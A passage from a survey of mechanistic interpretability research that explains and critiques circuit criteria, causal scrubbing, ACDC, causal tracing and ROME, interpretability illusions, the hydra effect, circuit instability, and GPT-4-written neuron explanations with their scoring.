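- **Completeness:** |F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)| is small for every set K of heads in the circuit.
- **Minimality:** for every head v in the circuit, there is a set K of other heads in the circuit for which |F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)| is large.

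Suppose a model has two heads, A and B. The model scores 3 with either head alone or with both, because the second head adds nothing when the first is working. The circuit {A} also scores 3, so it is perfectly faithful. But if a researcher removes A from both the circuit and the model, the circuit scores 0 while the model still scores 3 through B. The difference gives an incompleteness score of 3, which shows that the circuit is missing B.

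The circuit {A, B} is complete. It is also minimal, although removing A alone changes nothing. The criterion allows the researcher to remove B first, and removing A then lowers the score from 3 to 0.

In the test of faithfulness, the indirect-object circuit scored 0.46 below the full model's 3.56, a gap of 13%. A simpler circuit scored only 0.1 below the full model, although it had 13 heads, half as many, and no backup or negative name movers. Judged by faithfulness alone, the simpler circuit would therefore be the better one.

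Completeness was harder to establish, because 26 heads can form about 67 million sets K. When Wang and colleagues chose K at random or removed a whole group of heads, the 26-head circuit's incompleteness scores were small. The same tests showed that the simpler circuit was incomplete. But when they built K one head at a time to maximize the score, the 26-head circuit scored 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. The simpler circuit did about equally badly. The worst sets mixed heads from several groups, so the researchers could not tell what the circuit was missing.

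The backup name movers show how a circuit can look complete when it isn't. Removing all three regular name movers lowered the logit difference by only 5%, because the backup heads took over. Path patching on the intact model had not revealed that these heads could act as replacements. Wang and colleagues suspected that GPT-2 had learned to compensate because its training randomly switched off parts of the network, but they did not test this.

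Every head passed the minimality test, but some only narrowly. One S-inhibition head scored 0.77 after the other three had been removed, while two backup heads each scored 0.04, about 1% of the original logit difference. The test is also lenient, because the researcher can choose a different K for each head, and because it uses the absolute value of the change, so a head counts as necessary even if removing it improves performance. One name mover passed even though removing it after the other two raised the logit difference from 1.91 to 2.11.

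All three criteria apply only to attention heads. Wang and colleagues left the blocks of ordinary neurons running throughout, and when they removed every block except the first, the full model's logit difference fell to −1.1. The circuit therefore describes how heads move information between words, but it depends on other computations that nobody had explained.

The explanation did lead to a correct prediction, however. If the model finds the answer by detecting which name is repeated, repeating "Mary" as well should cause errors. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the part about John giving something, the wrong name had the higher logit 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. The rate was 0.4% when the added sentence repeated "John" instead, so adding a sentence did not by itself cause the errors. They conceded that someone could have found these examples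 without knowing the circuit. They also saw the S-inhibition heads attending to the second "Mary", which their explanation did not cover.

Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) raised the more general concern that researchers usually find a circuit using one narrow type of prompt. If the wording changes, the model may reuse the same heads, use them differently, or rely on other heads entirely.

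### Causal scrubbing

Removing a head tests whether it matters, but an explanation usually also includes a claim about why it matters, for example that it records where a repeated name first appeared. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues published in 2022, introduced a general test for such claims. Wang and colleagues had done their study at Redwood, an AI safety organization.

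The researcher writes the hypothesis as a simple program and matches each step of the program to a part of the network. If the hypothesis is right, each part's activation should be interchangeable between any two inputs for which the matching step gives the same result.

Suppose a network receives three numbers, and the hypothesis is that part A checks whether the first is above 3, part B does the same for the second, and the network outputs "yes" if either check succeeds. Under this hypothesis, the third number and part C don't matter. When the input is (5, 6, 7), a researcher can replace A's activation with the one from a run on (8, 0, 4), because 8 is also above 3. B's replacement can come from (1, 9, 2), and C's can come from any input. If the output changes, something in the hypothesis is wrong.

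Causal scrubbing works backwards from the output, choosing each replacement at random from all the inputs that the hypothesis allows. It makes all the replacements in the same run, so the network may process fragments of dozens of inputs at once. If the hypothesis is right, every swap should leave the network's performance unchanged. The interchange interventions of 2020 and 2021 instead swapped activations that should change the output, and compared the result with the hypothesized algorithm's prediction. Redwood Research preferred real activations from other inputs to zeros or averages, because zeros and averages can give later layers values unlike those they normally receive.

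The usual score is the share of performance that survives. Loss is the error that training reduces, so a lower loss is better:

share recovered = (baseline loss − scrubbed loss) / (baseline loss − original loss)

Redwood tested an explanation of induction heads in a small two-layer model. These heads help continue repeated text. If "A B" appeared earlier and "A" appears again, they raise the probability of "B". The simple hypothesis was that the head finds a position where the previous token matches the current one, then copies the token at that position. Only 35% of the performance survived the test on web text chosen because this strategy often works there. When the researchers let the head compare three consecutive tokens and allowed more information through from the first layer, the share rose to 86%.

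This is good evidence that the simple account left out a lot. The improvement to 86% is harder to interpret, because a hypothesis that lets more information through permits fewer replacements, which makes the test easier. At the extreme, a hypothesis that permits no replacements always recovers 100% and explains nothing. *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, a companion post, acknowledges that the final hypotheses were neither fully specific nor fully understandable to people.

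The percentage of performance recovered can also overstate how good a hypothesis is. Redwood's most detailed hypothesis about a network that checks whether parentheses balance recovered 72% of the network's performance, but the scrubbed network's loss was 1.22. Always giving "balanced" a 26% chance, its actual share in the data, would have produced a lower loss of 0.57. The percentage was measured from a baseline, the network's loss after the labels had been shuffled. This loss was very high because the network was nearly always very confident, so even a poor result could recover most of the gap between the baseline and the network's original loss.

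The researchers were explicit that passing does not prove a hypothesis. They listed several ways in which a wrong or incomplete one could pass:

- If two features always occur together in the data, the test cannot tell which one the network detects.
- If a hypothesis ignores parts that work against the behaviour, such as the negative name movers, the remaining parts can seem to explain more than they do.
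- If two activations are correlated in a harmful way, replacing them independently can remove the harm and make the hypothesis look better.

They suggested letting an opponent make the hypothesis more specific in whatever way would change the score most, to expose anything it omitted.

Variengien later used causal scrubbing to test the indirect-object circuit, scrubbing every attention head outside the circuit but not the blocks of ordinary neurons. Buck Shlegeris, who worked on both projects, described Redwood's results on that circuit as mediocre. In comments on the original post, he wrote that causal scrubbing had helped convince the team to give up interpretability research, because their explanations of even small models scored poorly. In another comment, a team member admitted that the team did not really know what scores such as 50% meant.

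### Searching for circuits automatically

Causal scrubbing requires an initial hypothesis, and researchers had found the indirect-object circuit through a lot of manual work. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues automated the search for a circuit's connections in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). Their algorithm, ACDC, treats the model as a graph. The nodes are attention heads and blocks of neurons, and an edge is the contribution of one node's output to a later node's input.

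ACDC starts with the complete graph G and keeps a working copy, H. It begins at the output and examines each incoming edge in turn. It replaces what the edge carries with the value from a corrupted prompt, such as a sentence with different names, and deletes the edge permanently if

D(G, H without the edge) − D(G, H) < τ

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of predicted probabilities differ and is 0 if they are identical. The researcher chooses the threshold τ, and a lower τ usually keeps more edges. The algorithm then repeats the process for earlier nodes until it reaches the input.

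Conmy and colleagues compared the results with circuits other researchers had found by hand. They varied the threshold and recorded what share of the hand-found edges ACDC recovered and what share of the other edges it wrongly included. They summarized the trade-off as an area under a curve, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0.5 for random selection. The table also shows two earlier methods they adapted. Subnetwork probing learns which parts to switch off, and head importance ranks parts using gradients.

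| Behaviour | ACDC | Subnetwork probing | Head importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completing Python documentation | 0.982 | 0.937 | 0.805 |
| Indirect objects | 0.869 | 0.823 | 0.789 |
| Choosing a later year | 0.853 | 0.806 | 0.693 |

In the last task, the model completes a sentence such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. In one run, ACDC kept 68 of the model's roughly 32,000 edges. All 68 were in the circuit that researchers had found by hand, but they were only about a quarter of that circuit's 262 edges, as Conmy and colleagues implemented it.

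These scores measure agreement with earlier researchers, who might have been wrong. Conmy and colleagues warned that the hand-found circuits probably contained unnecessary edges and lacked important ones. For example, on the documentation task, where ACDC scored highest, the full model gave the right variable name a logit 0.48 higher than the wrong ones on average. When the 37-edge circuit used as the right answer was run alone, this difference was −1.6, so the circuit could not do the task. Its discoverers had suggested those edges without software to test them.

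Two other networks avoided this problem because a compiler had built them to run known programs. ACDC recovered both circuits perfectly when the replacement values were zeros, but scored 0.679 on one and 0.200 on the other when the values came from corrupted inputs. Its score for the indirect-object circuit also fell, from 0.869 to 0.589, when it used the logit difference instead of the divergence. Other researchers soon studied this sensitivity to the choice of metric more closely.

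Conmy and colleagues also tested the methods on networks with shuffled weights, which could no longer do the task, as a baseline. With all three methods, the circuits matched the trained network much better than the shuffled one. But the two older methods could also partly fit the shuffled network, particularly when parts were replaced with zeros, which suggests that these methods are more likely to find circuits that don't exist.

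ACDC can also miss redundant parts, as in the example with heads A and B. If it tests A first, it deletes A because B makes up for the loss. Removing B would then do damage, so ACDC keeps B and returns the circuit {B}, which is faithful but incomplete. Conmy and colleagues confirmed this in a tiny transformer with two interchangeable heads. Similarly, ACDC found the negative name movers in GPT-2 only at a very low threshold, where it also kept many heads that Wang and colleagues had not described.

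### Modular addition: checking the weights as well

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied a much smaller network, so they could also check their explanation against the weights. The network, a one-layer transformer, learned to add two numbers from 0 to 112, subtracting 113 whenever the sum reached 113 or more, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. It trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got all the training pairs right but failed on the rest until about 10,000 passes through the training data, when its accuracy on them suddenly rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking.

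Nanda and colleagues concluded that the network converts numbers into angles and adds them by rotation. For a frequency k, the number a becomes the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113. The network combines the sines and cosines of the two angles:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

The network then gives each possible answer c a logit made up of terms of the form cos(w(a + b − c)), which equal 1 when c is the right answer. With one frequency, some wrong answers would score almost as high, but the network adds cosines at five frequencies (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), and for wrong answers these largely cancel out.

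The evidence came from three places:

- **Weights:** the matrix that turns neuron activations into logits consisted almost entirely of ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. The part left over was less than 0.55% of the matrix by size.
- **Activations:** a formula using a single frequency explained more than 85% of the variation in 433 of the 512 neurons. Sums of the predicted cosines explained 95% of the variation in the logits.
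- **Ablations:** replacing those 433 neurons with their formulas raised the loss by only 3%. Removing the ten directions from the neuron activations raised it from almost zero to 5.27, which is worse than guessing at random. Removing everything except the five frequencies from the logits lowered it by 70%.

The last result supports the claim that the network relies on the five frequencies to make correct predictions, but it also shows that the explanation leaves out some structure in the network that makes those predictions slightly worse.

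These kinds of evidence are more independent of each other than a series of ablations would be. An ablation can mislead by giving later layers unfamiliar inputs, but reading the weights avoids this problem because it does not involve running the network. The formulas also covered every possible input, whereas Wang and colleagues could test only a sample of sentences from 15 templates.

Nanda and colleagues then used the explanation to study training. They measured the loss with only the key frequencies and with those frequencies removed. The rotation method began to develop after about 1,400 passes through the data, long before the network's accuracy on new pairs jumped. Accuracy jumped as training removed the answers the network had memorized. These measures could not predict when the jump would happen, and they applied only to this kind of task. The analysis also took a lot of manual work,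 even for this tiny network.

An explanation this detailed may still hold for only some networks. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier research in which different training settings produced qualitatively different mechanisms for the same task. Chughtai and colleagues (2023) extended the rotation account to other mathematical operations, but Stander and colleagues (2024) reached a contradictory conclusion. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) reports that both papers passed peer review, and that a third paper later found that each was partly right but that their methods made the results impossible to compare directly.

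## 2023 to 2026: how intervention tests can mislead

In ablation and patching, researchers change a network and record what happens, so these methods seemed able to settle questions that heatmaps and probes could not. From 2023, researchers found that explanations inferred from the results could still be wrong. One of the first cases concerned where language models store facts.

### Where a model stores a fact

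Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for the parts of GPT-2 XL that recall facts such as the Space Needle being in Seattle. Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times:

1. Run the normal prompt and save every activation.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the numbers that represent "Space Needle", so that the model usually loses the answer.
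3. Repeat the noisy run with one saved activation put back.

The effect of restoring an activation is the probability of "Seattle" in the third run minus its probability in the second. Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one activation at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. At that token, restoring the output of blocks of ordinary neurons recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring the output of attention recovered only 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that neuron blocks in the middle layers recall facts about the subject.

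They tested this by editing a single block. Their method, ROME, treats one of the block's weight matrices as a lookup table, in which the activations for "Space Needle" are a key that retrieves a value. ROME changes the matrix slightly so that the same key retrieves a value that leads the model to answer "Paris". On 10,000 test facts, edited models gave the new answer 99.8% of the time. Ordinary training of one layer on the new fact reached 99.6%, but Meng and colleagues found that ROME was better at carrying the change over to paraphrases while leaving other facts unchanged.

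In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found that tracing results for individual facts barely predicted how well edits at a given layer would work, although the edits had seemed to confirm the tracing. One of them, Been Kim, had co-written the randomization tests on saliency maps. The team took 652 facts that the model GPT-J knew and edited each one at nine layers. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, edits should work best there. At layer 6, ROME's usual target in this model, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

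A ceiling effect may explain part of this. ROME's average success was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so tracing had little variation to predict. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other tasks, such as erasing a fact. Across all these combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average. That left more for tracing to explain, but it still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

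Researchers have suggested that many layers could store a fact, and that an edit to one layer can override what the others contribute. Tracing may correctly show where information about a fact appears as the model reads a prompt, but a successful edit at that place would not confirm the tracing, because it shows only that a change there can alter the answer.

### Patches that open a dormant path

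*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) described one way intervention tests can mislead. Researchers had begun to patch single directions in a layer's activations instead of whole components, since a feature may be spread across many neurons. Distributed alignment search, which Geiger and others introduced in 2023, trains such a direction until patching along it changes the output as a hypothesis predicts. Makelov and colleagues showed that patching along a direction can pass this test by activating a path that is inactive when the model runs normally.

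Their smallest example is a network with three hidden neurons that copies its input x to its output:

hidden neurons = (x, 0, x)

output = 2 × second neuron + third neuron

The first neuron isn't connected to the output. The second is connected but is always 0, so only the third carries x to the output. Suppose a researcher patches along the direction halfway between the first two neurons, from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1. The runs differ by 4 in the first neuron, and the patch splits this difference equally between the first two. The activations change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch looks like a complete success because the output matches the run with x = 5, but it didn't change the third neuron.

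Makelov and colleagues called this an interpretability illusion, meaning an explanation that passes the usual checks without reflecting the model's computation. They found a larger example in GPT-2 small's indirect-object task, where the S-inhibition heads carry information about whether the repeated name came first or second. They trained one direction in a neuron block between those heads and the name movers, and another in the running list of numbers at the same layer. The table shows the percentage by which patching reduced the logit difference between the right and wrong names. Above 100%, the wrong name has the higher logit on average.

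| Location | Trained direction | Direction without its disconnected part | Everything at that location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron block | 46.7% | 13.5% | −8% |
| Running list | 140.7% | 127.5% | 123.6% |

The disconnected part of a direction in the neuron block cannot affect the block's output. The block turns 3,072 activations into 768 numbers, so at least three-quarters of its dimensions are disconnected. Patching the whole block slightly helped the model give the right answer, which is strong evidence that the block does not normally carry the signal. When Makelov and colleagues replaced the block's weights with random numbers, they could still find a direction, and its effect was even stronger. For the direction in the running list, they removed the part that the name movers do not read. This direction held up much better. It also closely matched the direction to which the name movers'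 attention is most sensitive, with a similarity of 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions.

The same mechanism may explain the results of Hase and colleagues. Makelov and colleagues showed that a change along one direction could often imitate a ROME edit, but the change had almost no effect once they removed the direction's disconnected part. An edit could therefore work in a layer that doesn't store the fact.

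Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, defended distributed alignment search, which they had helped to develop. They argued that the supposed illusions were facts about how networks represent information, and that the test for them was faulty. In the small network, even the third neuron fails this test. Removing the disconnected part of that neuron's direction changes it from (0, 0, 1) to (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along the new direction gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, only 20% of the original effect.

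This figure holds only if the new direction is left shorter than 1. Makelov and colleagues rescaled directions to length 1, which brings the output back to 5. But the illusory direction also points along (0, 2, 1) once its disconnected part is removed, so it passes the test too. Wu and colleagues were therefore right that the test can't separate the two directions in this network, though not for the reason they gave. It can't because the network has only one output, so removing the disconnected part leaves only one possible direction. A neuron block in GPT-2 has 768 outputs, so the test can distinguish directions there.

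Wu and colleagues also objected to the evidence from GPT-2. Patching along the trained direction in the neuron block changed the model's answer only about 4% of the time, compared with 70% for the running list in their own replication. They interpreted this as a failure to find any relevant structure. The percentages in the table can also exaggerate an effect, since lowering the right name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 would count as about 50% without changing the answer. Makelov and colleagues had defended the measure by arguing that several components contribute to the signal, so one can matter without changing the answer alone. Wu and colleagues further objected that in separate experiments on facts, Makelov and colleagues had trained each direction on a single pair of facts, so it might not work for others. In the indirect-object experiments, however, Makelov and colleagues had tested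 the directions on new names and sentence templates.

Both teams found that the neuron block carries little or no information about the names' positions, but they disagreed about what to call a direction that changes the output anyway. Either way, a successful patch along a trained direction is weak evidence until someone has also patched the whole component.

### Parts that compensate for an ablation

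Ablation can also make an important part look unimportant, as the backup name movers in GPT-2 had shown. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-weight model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They measured each layer's importance for recalling facts both by how much the layer's own output added to the logit of the model's preferred answer and by how much that logit fell when they ablated the layer, replacing its output with outputs from other prompts.

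"The Hydra Effect" (McGrath et al., 2023) compared two measures of a layer's importance in a language model. The first was the layer's direct contribution to the logit of the model's preferred answer, and the second was how far that logit fell when the layer was ablated. McGrath and colleagues expected the fall to be at least as large as the direct contribution, because ablation can also disrupt later layers. For most layers and prompts it was smaller, and the two measures were only weakly correlated except in the late layers. In their examples, a later attention layer increased its contribution after the ablation, and many later MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the preferred answer, lowered it by less.

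Suppose an attention layer adds 2 to the logit, a later attention layer adds 0.5 and the neuron blocks subtract 1, for a total of 1.5. When the first layer is ablated, the later one adds 1.5 and the neuron blocks subtract 0.5, for a total of 1. The ablation lowers the logit by only 0.5, although the first layer was contributing 2.

McGrath and colleagues named this compensation after the mythical Hydra, which grew new heads when it lost one, though the compensation in the model they studied was usually partial. Wang and colleagues had suspected that GPT-2's backup heads came from dropout during training, but DeepMind had trained the model McGrath and colleagues studied without dropout, so dropout cannot be the only cause. Ablating several parts together can reveal such backups, but there are many combinations to test. GPT-2 small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs, and many more groups of three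 or more.

### Results that depend on the settings

A researcher who patches activations has to choose a corrupted prompt and a measure of the output. Zhang and Nanda (2024) found that the choice of corruption can change the result, and Lan and colleagues warn that switching between logits and probabilities can change which components seem most important. Suppose a corrupted run gives "Mary" and "John" a probability of 1% each. Restoring head A raises the logits of both names by 2, and restoring head B lowers the logit of "John" by 1:

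| | Probability of "Mary" | Logit of "Mary" minus logit of "John" |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted run | 1.0% | 0 |
| Head A restored | 6.6% | 0 |
| Head B restored | 1.0% | 1 |

Head A makes the model more likely to answer with a name, while head B helps it choose between the names. Only head A seems to matter when researchers measure probability, and only head B when they measure the logit difference. The right measure depends on which effect the researcher wants to explain.

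Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) showed that faithfulness scores for whole circuits are fragile too. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) tested a small Llama model on a task that requires choosing a later year. They found circuits with edge attribution patching, which saves time by estimating the effect of each patch from gradients. When the replacement values were activations from corrupted prompts, the circuit had 16 edges and disagreed with the full model on 20% of inputs. With average activations, it had 28 edges and disagreed on 19%. With averages taken separately for each position, it had 33 edges and disagreed on 41%.

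When Méloux and colleagues added random noise to the prompts, as in causal tracing, the circuit they found in GPT-2 small also changed with the amount of noise. But Meng and colleagues had reported that their tracing results held up under different noise settings.

### Circuits as estimates from a sample

Even with every setting fixed, the circuit a method finds depends on the prompts used. Shi and colleagues (2024) introduced statistical tests of whether a given circuit is necessary, sufficient and minimal. These tests begin after the circuit has been chosen, so they can't show whether another sample of prompts would have led to a different one.

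Méloux and colleagues examined this with the bootstrap, a standard statistical method that draws new datasets from the original one, repeating some examples and leaving out others. They used each of 100 such datasets to search for a circuit, across three tasks and three models. To compare two circuits, they divided the number of edges the circuits shared by the number found in either, which gives 1 for identical circuits and 0 for circuits with no shared edges. The average was 0.561, at which two circuits of 100 edges each would share about 72. With newly generated datasets the average was 0.790, which is odd because new data should normally vary at least as much as resampled data.

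One source of the instability is that an edge's effect differs between prompts. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of the exact effect was often about half the average effect, and for the gradient estimates it was often larger than the average. The average can still be precise. If the standard deviation is half the average, 100 prompts give a standard error of 5% of the average. But a circuit search keeps or discards each edge based on a cut-off, and when many edges score close to it, small errors determine which ones stay.

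The circuits in this study often reproduced the full model's behaviour poorly, which limits what the study shows about better circuits. Circuits found with resampled data disagreed with the full model on 44% of inputs on average. On the indirect-object task in one Llama model, the circuits had 3 to 12 edges and disagreed with the model on 69% to 82% of inputs. Circuits that reproduced the model's behaviour might be more stable.

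Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, asked whether the same parts of a model recur across examples of a task, and whether a task's circuit is specific to that task. They tested five models on six tasks, including addition and school science questions. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they selected the most important 10% of the model's parts, then defined the task's circuit as the parts selected for at least half the prompts. They did this once with whole components (attention heads and neuron blocks) and once with single neurons.

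| | Whole components | Single neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Share of one prompt's selected parts that are in the task's circuit (median) | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Extra accuracy lost by removing a task's own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

Most of the component circuits passed the usual test of necessity, since removing them hurt performance more than removing random components of the same number and type. But removing another task's circuit hurt performance almost as much. The circuits shared many neuron blocks that the model probably needs for nearly everything. In one Llama model, 17 components belonged to all six circuits, and 14 of them were neuron blocks. Addition was an exception, since removing the components found in its circuit but not in another task's reduced accuracy by 95% on addition and by 25% on the other tasks.

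A second discovery method gave the same broad contrast between components and neurons, but it selected different parts. The two methods' component circuits for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23 on the scale that Méloux and colleagues used, while the first method's circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. The choice of method therefore affected the circuit more than the choice of task.

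### Several explanations for the same evidence

Testing more prompts can reduce sampling error, but it can't distinguish between two explanations that predict the same result for every prompt and every intervention tried. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call a set of explanations that the available evidence cannot tell apart an equivalence class. An explanation is identifiable only to the extent that the evidence narrows this class. For example, if ablating a circuit changes the model's behaviour, this establishes the ablation's effect on the tested prompts, but not that the circuit is the only place where the behaviour could be located.

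An earlier study by Méloux and others (2025) searched exhaustively through possible explanations of very small networks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports that the search found many incompatible explanations, even for random networks. Many circuits remained after the researchers required them to be both faithful and minimal. The existence of many such circuits could also explain why circuits found in larger models are unstable, but Méloux and colleagues caution that their 2026 results do not prove this, because sampling error and rough estimates also produce instability.

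*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes two causes of the problem. In underspecification, many explanations fit the data equally well. This mainly affects probes, saliency maps and other methods that don't intervene on the network. In overdetermination, the network contains several mechanisms that are each enough to produce the behaviour. This mainly affects ablation and circuit discovery.

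The remedy for underspecification is to restrict which explanations count before testing them. Causal abstraction, in which a researcher matches an algorithm's variables to a network's activations, needs the same remedy if nothing limits how the matching works. Suppose a network correctly adds three digits, x + y + z, and has a different set of activations for every input. A researcher could write a table that labels each set of activations with values for x + y and z. To change x + y to 9 in a run on (1, 2, 3), the researcher looks up the activations for (4, 5, 3) and substitutes them, and the network outputs 12, as predicted. A table labelled with x and y + z works just as well. Both hypotheses get a perfect score because the tables supply the intermediate sums, whether or not the network computes them.

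Sutter and colleagues (2025) showed that causal abstraction can succeed even on random networks if there are no limits on how an explanation's variables are matched to the network's internal states. Allowing only linear matchings would rule out those that work like lookup tables, but it assumes that the network stores its variables linearly, which needs separate evidence.

Overdetermination calls for more varied interventions. If two heads, A and B, are interchangeable, removing both shows that they matter, but removing either one alone does not. The correct explanation is that either head is enough, so no further experiment will show whether the circuit is really {A} or {B}. Preferring simpler explanations doesn't help either, because the two circuits are the same size.

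In a real dispute, researchers may not know at first which problem they have, or whether their explanations are rivals. For example, Chughtai and colleagues and Stander and colleagues disagreed about how small networks carry out mathematical operations. The 2025 paper that reconciled their accounts had to put both into a common framework first. Settling the disagreement required a test for which the two accounts predicted different results. Repeating either team's experiments on more networks would probably not have been enough.

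## 2023 to 2026: scoring written explanations of neurons and features

Finding a single circuit could take a team months, and even an old language model such as GPT-2 XL has about 300,000 neurons. In 2023 a team at OpenAI tried to have another language model write an explanation of each neuron. There were far too many explanations to check by hand, so the team also needed a way to score them automatically.

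### GPT-4 explains GPT-2

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 both to write the explanations and to test them. Nick Cammarata, who had worked on the curve detectors, had the initial idea. The method has three steps:

1. Show GPT-4 some passages of text with the neuron's activation on each token, and ask for a short explanation of what the neuron responds to.
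2. Give GPT-4 the explanation and some passages without the activations, and ask it to predict the activation on each token.
3. Compute the correlation between the predicted activations and the real ones.

The result is the simulation score. It is 1 when the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the real activations, and about 0 when the two are unrelated. For real activations a and predictions s, with averages ā and s̄, it is

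score = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(sᵢ − s̄) / √[Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(sᵢ − s̄)²]

Suppose a neuron's activations on the five words "We left Paris with bread" are 0, 0, 8, 0 and 2. If the explanation is "the city of Paris", GPT-4 might predict 0, 0, 10, 0 and 0. Both lists average 2, so the score is 60 / √(48 × 80), or about 0.97. The explanation omits the neuron's response to "bread", but this lowers the score only slightly. The explanation "bread", with predictions of 0, 0, 0, 0 and 10, would score 0, although the neuron does respond to that word. Like the *Distill* team's weighting of activations by size, the score depends mostly on the strongest activations.

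Bills and colleagues used GPT-4 to explain all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. More than 1,000 explanations scored at least 0.8, but OpenAI acknowledged in its summary that the vast majority scored poorly and that most of the well-explained neurons were not very interesting. GPT-4's explanations were also worse than human-written ones. Scores improved when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its explanation after seeing the neuron's activations on them. A low score is hard to interpret because the explanation may be wrong, GPT-4 may be bad at predicting activations from a correct explanation, or the neuron may do something that no short sentence can describe.

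Bills and colleagues also tried an ablation check, replacing the neuron's real activations in GPT-2 with the predicted ones. If the explanation is good, the model's output should change less than when the neuron is fixed at its average activation. Explanations with higher correlations generally did better on this check, but even a correlation of about 0.9 left much of the neuron's effect unexplained. The team used correlation for most of their results because it was much simpler to compute.

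### False positives, false negatives and causal effects

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested a sample of 300 explanations from the method's top 0.6%, the about 1,700 that scored at least 0.8. They read each explanation as a claim that the neuron activates on everything the explanation describes and on nothing else.

To look for false positives, they had a language model list 20 words or phrases that fitted the explanation and put each into a sentence. To look for false negatives, they searched a large collection of text for phrases that activated the neuron and checked whether the explanation covered them. Precision, the share of phrases fitting the explanation that activated the neuron, averaged 0.64. Recall, the share of activating phrases that the explanation covered, averaged 0.50. One neuron that supposedly responded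 to days of the week did not activate on "Thursday" in one sentence but did activate in a sentence about the Declaration of Independence.

Such explanations can get high simulation scores because of how the test passages are chosen. Each score came from ten passages, five with the neuron's strongest activations and five picked at random. Huang and colleagues imagined a neuron that activates only on "2000", with the explanation "the years 2000 and 2001". Half of what the explanation describes is wrong, but the error shows up only if a random passage contains "2001". If one passage in a thousand does, the chance that any of the five will is

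1 − 0.999⁵ ≈ 0.5%

so the faulty explanation will nearly always get a perfect score.

Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero. This standard is strict, because an explanation that fits a neuron's strong activations well could fail on many weak ones that hardly affect the model. But they also found that among these 300 neurons, explanations with higher simulation scores did not do better on their test (the correlation was −0.1). The scores were all between 0.8 and 1, and this narrow range may have hidden a relationship, but users still can't rely on the score to pick the best of the high-scoring explanations.

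They then tested whether reading several neurons together would help. For each explanation, they trained one linear probe on the neurons whose explanations were most similar in meaning to it, and another on random neurons from a single layer. The F1 score combines precision and recall.

| Neurons used | F1, matching explanations | F1, random neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 1, without a probe | 0.56 | 0.00 |
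| 1, with a probe | 0.60 | 0.29 |
| 4, with a probe | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| 16, with a probe | 0.73 | 0.69 |

The best result in the table is the least informative, because 16 random neurons score nearly as well. Hewitt and Liang made the same point about powerful probes in 2019.

Huang and colleagues also used interchange interventions to test whether neurons had the effects their explanations implied. If a neuron represents years, copying its activation from "The year after 2000 is" into "The year after 2023 is" should make the model answer 2001. They tested explanations about numbers, verbs, times and places, choosing neurons in three ways: by explanation score, at random, and by how closely their activations tracked the relevant words in the test prompts. Neurons chosen by explanation score did no better than random ones on most tasks. For numbers, they did somewhat better than random ones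 but still far worse than neurons chosen for how closely they tracked the words.

Huang and colleagues found no task on which changing a single neuron changed the answer, so little should be expected from one neuron here. The comparison with the third method is more damaging because that method did better with the same number of neurons, which means the explanations had failed to identify better neurons that were available.

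Some explanations were also too vague to be proved wrong. More than 30% contained the phrase "related to". One explanation, "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", left it unclear whether question marks were included. Huang and colleagues suggested that a programming language might be a better medium for explanations than English.

### Detection and fuzzing

By 2024 many researchers had moved from neurons to the features of sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to represent a model's activations using a few features from a large learned set. One autoencoder can have millions of features, so simulation took a lot of compute. Each feature is also inactive on nearly all text, so the hard part of describing it is saying when it will be active at all.

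The research group EleutherAI gave the example of a feature that activates on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The explanation "the word stop" is too broad, with high recall but low precision, while "stop after don't" is too narrow and has the reverse problem. Simulation scoring favours the broad explanation, because predicting an activation on every "stop" can still produce a high correlation.

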